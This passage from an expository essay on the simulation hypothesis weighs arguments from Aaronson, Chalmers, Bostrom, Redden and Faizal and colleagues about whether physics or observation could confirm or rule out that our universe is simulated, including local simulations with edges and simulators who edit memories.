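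Vazza's calculation is therefore good evidence against the version of the idea in which someone in a universe like ours simulates the whole Earth in fine detail. Aaronson similarly argues that a computer has to fit inside the universe where it runs, so our simulators would presumably live in a bigger universe than ours and wouldn't be our descendants. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, uses a theorem about programs that contain their own description to argue that a universe could even simulate itself. His result covers what is computable in principle and doesn't address the energy needed.

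### Claims of a proof that we are not simulated

In 2025 four physicists claimed to have ruled out every simulation, cheap or expensive. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, rely mainly on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms capable of expressing arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as long as a computer could list the axioms. The argument runs as follows:

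1. A complete theory of physics would be a set of axioms of this kind.
2. Some truths about the physical world would therefore be impossible to derive by computation.
3. A simulation can only compute.
4. So no simulation could reproduce the whole of our universe.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that the argument confuses proving facts about a system with running it. His example is the Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is on or off and simple rules about its neighbours determine its next state. No program can work out, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. But a laptop can run any finite pattern step by step, because computing the next step doesn't require knowing whether the pattern will settle down.

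This objection seems decisive unless nature does something that no computer can do. Faizal and colleagues cite results of this kind, such as a proof that no general method can tell whether a material has a gap between its two lowest energy levels. But that proof concerns infinitely large materials. For any finite piece, a computer can calculate the gap to any precision, given enough time.

The four physicists fill the gap left by Gödel's theorem with a "truth predicate", a rule that identifies true statements but that no program can compute, and propose that it is part of nature. If it is, a computer can't fully reproduce nature, but this assumes what they set out to prove. They defended the idea in a reply in the *Journal of Holography Applications in Physics* (2026), explaining that these uncomputable truths belong to nature and don't depend on human minds. That answers a different critic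 but doesn't address Redden's objection. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026) objects that an appeal to "non-algorithmic understanding" is closer to theology than to physics.

Aaronson had already pointed out in 2024 that even if our physics is uncomputable, a larger universe with uncomputable physics of its own could still simulate ours. Proving that no ordinary computer could simulate our universe would therefore not rule out simulators with more powerful computers.

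Retellings also tend to exaggerate such claims. In *Because you asked*, Aaronson addressed earlier news reports that physicists had disproved the simulation hypothesis. The paper behind those reports was about why one method of simulating certain quantum systems has problems, and it made no such claim.

### Why evidence can favour a simulation but not rule one out

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that we can never prove we aren't in a simulation, because a good enough simulation would contain the same evidence as an unsimulated universe. He thinks we could, however, get very strong evidence that we are in one.

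Strong evidence might come from simulators who wanted to be found. They could publish the program's code and let people watch mountains move as someone edited it. Aaronson says he would have to change his mind if a Windows error screen appeared across the whole sky. One of his readers replies that anyone who sees the stars spell out a message should get a psychiatric evaluation first. That is sensible if only one person sees it. If cameras on several continents recorded the same thing, illness would not explain it, though a hoax with satellites still might.

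Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the universe isn't simulated, a 10 percent chance that it is a crude simulation and a 10 percent chance that it is a perfect one. If physicists could run every possible test and found no trace of a program, they would rule out a crude simulation. The remaining odds would be 80 to 10, so the probability of a simulation would fall from 20 percent to about 11 percent. Testing could not lower it further, because a perfect simulation passes every test that a real universe passes.

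Aaronson doubts that the question of whether the universe is simulated means much if it has no observable consequences. In their 2024 debate, Chalmers replied that it is clearly meaningful to whoever is running the simulation.

### Looking for an edge

Chalmers also discusses local simulations, which model only part of a world in detail, such as New York or the solar system. These are easier to expose than simulations of a whole universe because they have an edge, and the program has to handle everything that crosses it. People in a simulated New York would phone relatives in London, read foreign news and go on holiday, so the program would soon have to simulate much of the rest of the planet.

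An edge beyond the planets would take much less computation to hide, because so little crosses it. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, is about a light day from Earth and normally sends back 160 bits of data a second. A pocket calculator could generate data at that rate, although making the data agree with other spacecraft and with theories of the Sun's magnetic field would be harder. Starlight carries far more information, and astronomers with different telescopes have to see the same stars. Still, simulating only the light would take a much simpler program than simulating the stars themselves.

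A crew's journey would be harder to fake than a probe's. A crew that travelled past the edge of the detailed region and came home would bring back rocks, photographs and years of memories, all of which would have to stand up to later study. The simulators could extend the region to follow the crew, so Baxter's limit depends on how far humans spread.

### Simulators who can edit the result

The designer of a hangar or a wheel can't undo a mistake once the subject has seen it, but someone running a simulation might be able to. Bostrom suggests that if a simulated person noticed an anomaly, the simulators could edit that person's brain before the news spread, or go back a few seconds and rerun events without the mistake. One of Aaronson's readers thinks rewinding would be easy for anyone capable of simulating a universe, since software could detect when someone found a glitch and rewind automatically.

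If the simulators can edit both the world and the subject's memory, the usual precautions are useless. Tossing a coin to choose a check keeps a designer from preparing for it, but these simulators can wait for the result and then change it. A written record doesn't help either, because they can rewrite the notebook along with the memory. The subject should therefore expect a history with no reported glitches, whether the program makes mistakes often or never.

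The same reader says, however, that the simulators would leave the glitch alone if they were running the program to find out how people react to discovering that they are in it.
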